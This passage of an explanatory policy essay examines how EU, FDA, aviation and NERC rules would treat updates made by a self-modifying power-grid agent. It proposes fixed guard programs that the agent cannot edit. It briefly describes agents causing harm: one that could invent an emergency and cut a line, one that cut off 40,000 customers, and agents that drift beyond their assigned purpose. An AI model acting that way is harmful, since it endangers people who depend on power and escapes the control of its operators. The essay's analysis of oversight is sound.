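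In Energy Central's *Why not let AI operate the power grid?*, the blogger Tom Alrich argues that an agent should never control the grid. Alrich writes that the grid needs "100% certainty" that an agent won't invent an emergency and switch off a line. No human operator could meet that standard either. Alrich's better argument is that nobody can fully audit a language model or be sure they have fixed a fault in it. This applies less to a short program written by a model, because engineers can read and test the program before it runs.

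In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, with partner agencies, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It advises against letting language models make safety decisions, and recommends human oversight and a way to keep operating if the AI fails. Like NERC's white paper, it focuses more on keeping people in charge than on approving an agent's future versions.

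### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act has a rule for systems that change after approval, but it covers only high-risk systems. These include AI meant as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Critical digital infrastructure includes public communications networks.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July and narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function if its provider, usually the company that developed it, intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. A system meant solely to optimise performance, improve service efficiency or automate tasks does not have one.

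The load-balancing agent in the earlier example, which cut off 40,000 customers while trying to save power, would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. Its provider could describe its purpose as efficiency, even though its failure blocked emergency calls. The original definition also covered components whose failure endangers people, but the new explanation is less clear about those. The European Commission's draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, mentioned in Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, may help settle such cases.

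A self-evolving agent could also move beyond the purpose its provider gave it. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) notes that the Act fits poorly with agents whose real purpose emerges from their own behaviour. For example, an agent first used to save power might start deciding which customers stay connected during a shortage, even though nobody chose to use it for that.

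The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They also delayed the obligations for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. A system already in service by then will generally come under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. A self-evolving agent could come under them by redesigning itself.

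### Changes fixed at the first assessment

Before a high-risk system goes into service, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. For critical infrastructure, the provider does this without an outside body. An operator that builds its own agent would therefore assess its own work, although the authorities can ask for the documents later.

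A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives a new operating system or software architecture as an example of a change that may affect compliance.

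Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn in service. It exempts changes to the system and its performance if the provider had determined them by the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements as it changes.

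Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. A broad plan saves later assessments but takes more work to justify. Because infrastructure providers assess themselves, they may also be tempted to write a vague plan and treat every later change as foreseen.

Small updates can be hard to classify as substantial or not. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses AI to rank job applicants and lowers the score needed to reach the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but the system now carries different risks. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial change.

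Another of Schnurr's examples shows how an update can follow its plan and still cause harm. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of an operation and another to monitor patients afterwards. The second system bases its alarms partly on the first one's risk score. The first system's supplier retrains it on data from more recent patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, so the second system's alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed that system.

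Mobile networks have the same kind of dependency. If one agent tilts antennas and another moves phones between cells, a new tilting rule changes the traffic that the second agent has to manage. A plan that tests only the first agent could miss this effect, so the operator would have to test the two together.

### How medical and aviation regulators handle updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to approving updates in advance. Since a change in the law in late 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its medical device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without a new application. The FDA's guidance of December 2024, on devices that use AI, asks for three parts:

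- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the release to users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together

Changes made under the plan must keep the device safe, effective and within its intended use. The FDA expects the plan to cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and these may include automatic updates. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

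Caption Health, whose software helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early user of this approach. The FDA authorised the software in 2020 with a plan for later changes. By 2025, only a small minority of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list had such plans, so there is still little evidence about how well the plans work over many updates.

Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, but not models that keep learning in flight. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 AI roadmap separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, and starts with learned AI. Engineers can still use data collected in service to train a new version on the ground, but that version needs its own safety evidence before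 it flies. Freezing a model delays useful improvements, but it ensures that the safety evidence applies to the version on the aircraft.

Older aviation software rules do allow some changes without a new approval. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a manufacturer can set aside part of a program that the airline may change, within limits fixed at certification, without going back to the regulator. The manufacturer must show that no such change can interfere with the protected rest of the program or reduce safety. Chen's radio design has a similar protected part, the gates, which its agent can't alter.

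### Three updates to one agent

Suppose an agent handles emergency disconnections on a European power grid. When generation suddenly falls short, the grid's frequency drops from its normal 50 hertz, and the agent disconnects some customers to prevent a wider blackout. It estimates the shortage from how fast the frequency is falling:

*P* = (2*H* / 50) × *r*

Here *P* is the shortage as a share of the total load, and *r* is the fall in frequency in hertz per second. *H* measures the energy stored in the grid's spinning machines, as the number of seconds for which it could supply the full load. If *H* is 4 and the frequency falls by 0.5 hertz per second, the shortage is 8 percent. (The agent and its numbers are invented, but the formula is a standard one.)

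**A tuned parameter.** *H* falls as solar farms replace conventional power stations. If it drops to 3 while the agent still uses 4, the agent estimates an 8 percent shortage as 10.7 percent and disconnects a third more customers than it needs to. Letting the agent update *H* is therefore useful, and a plan can describe this precisely, for example by allowing any value between 2.5 and 6, with tests across the whole range.

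But a range isn't enough. If the true value of *H* is 6 and the agent uses 2.5, it disconnects only about 42 percent of what it should, and the frequency keeps falling. The plan also has to specify how the agent estimates *H*, how large an error is acceptable, and what it does when its measurements disagree. As the Optus timer showed, the plan's tests must also check for more than the problem a new value is meant to solve.

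**A new algorithm from an approved list.** The agent might have two other methods. One disconnects 5 percent of the load each time the frequency passes a fixed threshold, and the other combines measurements from many places. With three methods there are only six possible switches, so engineers can test each one on recorded disturbances. The plan must also state when the agent may switch and, as in Schnurr's hospital, cover other systems that depend on the result, such as a neighbouring grid whose disconnections are timed to follow the fixed thresholds.

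**Newly written code.** Suppose thousands of homes install batteries that respond to a falling frequency in ways none of the three methods accounts for, and the agent writes a fourth. The plan can't describe code that doesn't exist yet, so it can only specify the tests the code must pass. It might require the new method to do at least as well as the old ones on 500 recorded disturbances. But those recordings predate the batteries that made the new method necessary, so the method could pass all 500 tests and still fail in the first real emergency.

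The pass mark can also be too crude. Dziho built a demonstration model that sorts points on a power grid into normal ones and ones at risk of abnormal voltage. It classified 38 of 45 points (84 percent) correctly but missed five of the 21 at risk. A rewritten model that raised no false alarms but missed seven would have the same accuracy. If the plan required only that accuracy not fall, the rewritten model would pass despite missing a third of the points at risk.

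The table shows how three of the approaches would probably treat each update, if the agent counts as high-risk under the AI Act and a regulator applied the FDA's approach to the grid.

| Update | CIP-010-5 | EU AI Act | A plan like the FDA's |
|---|---|---|---|
| New value of *H* | No authorisation if security controls stay the same | No new assessment if the first one covered the range and its effects | Allowed if the plan sets the range and the tests |
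| Another approved method | The same, if the method is already installed | No new assessment if the first one covered the methods and the switching | Allowed if the plan lists and tests the methods |
| Newly written code | Authorisation if it alters a security control, possibly a standing one | New assessment if the code affects compliance or changes the purpose | New application, unless the plan described the change specifically |

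CIP-010-5 is the most permissive here because it requires only security checks. A North American utility would still face other limits, because a separate NERC standard has planners set the schedule for automatic disconnections. Under the aviation guidance, newly written code would need its own safety evidence before use, like any other new version.

One way to make the third update more specific is to approve a property of the code instead of the code itself. The plan could allow any new method that comes with a machine-checked proof that the method disconnects enough load to stop the frequency from falling below a set limit. But the proof would depend on a description of how the batteries behave. If the agent wrote that description too, the plan would need an independent way to check it.

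Alternatively, a regulator could approve fixed limits around the agent, as in the Simplex architecture. A separate program that the agent can't edit would stop it from disconnecting more than 15 percent of the load, and would switch to the fixed thresholds if the frequency fell too far. Power grids suit this better than mobile networks do, because engineers have equations for how the frequency responds. The regulator could assess the limits once and leave the agent free to rewrite its method. But by approving them, the regulator would accept the risk that a bad rewrite could still cut off up to 15 percent of the load for no reason, including homes where people rely on medical equipment.
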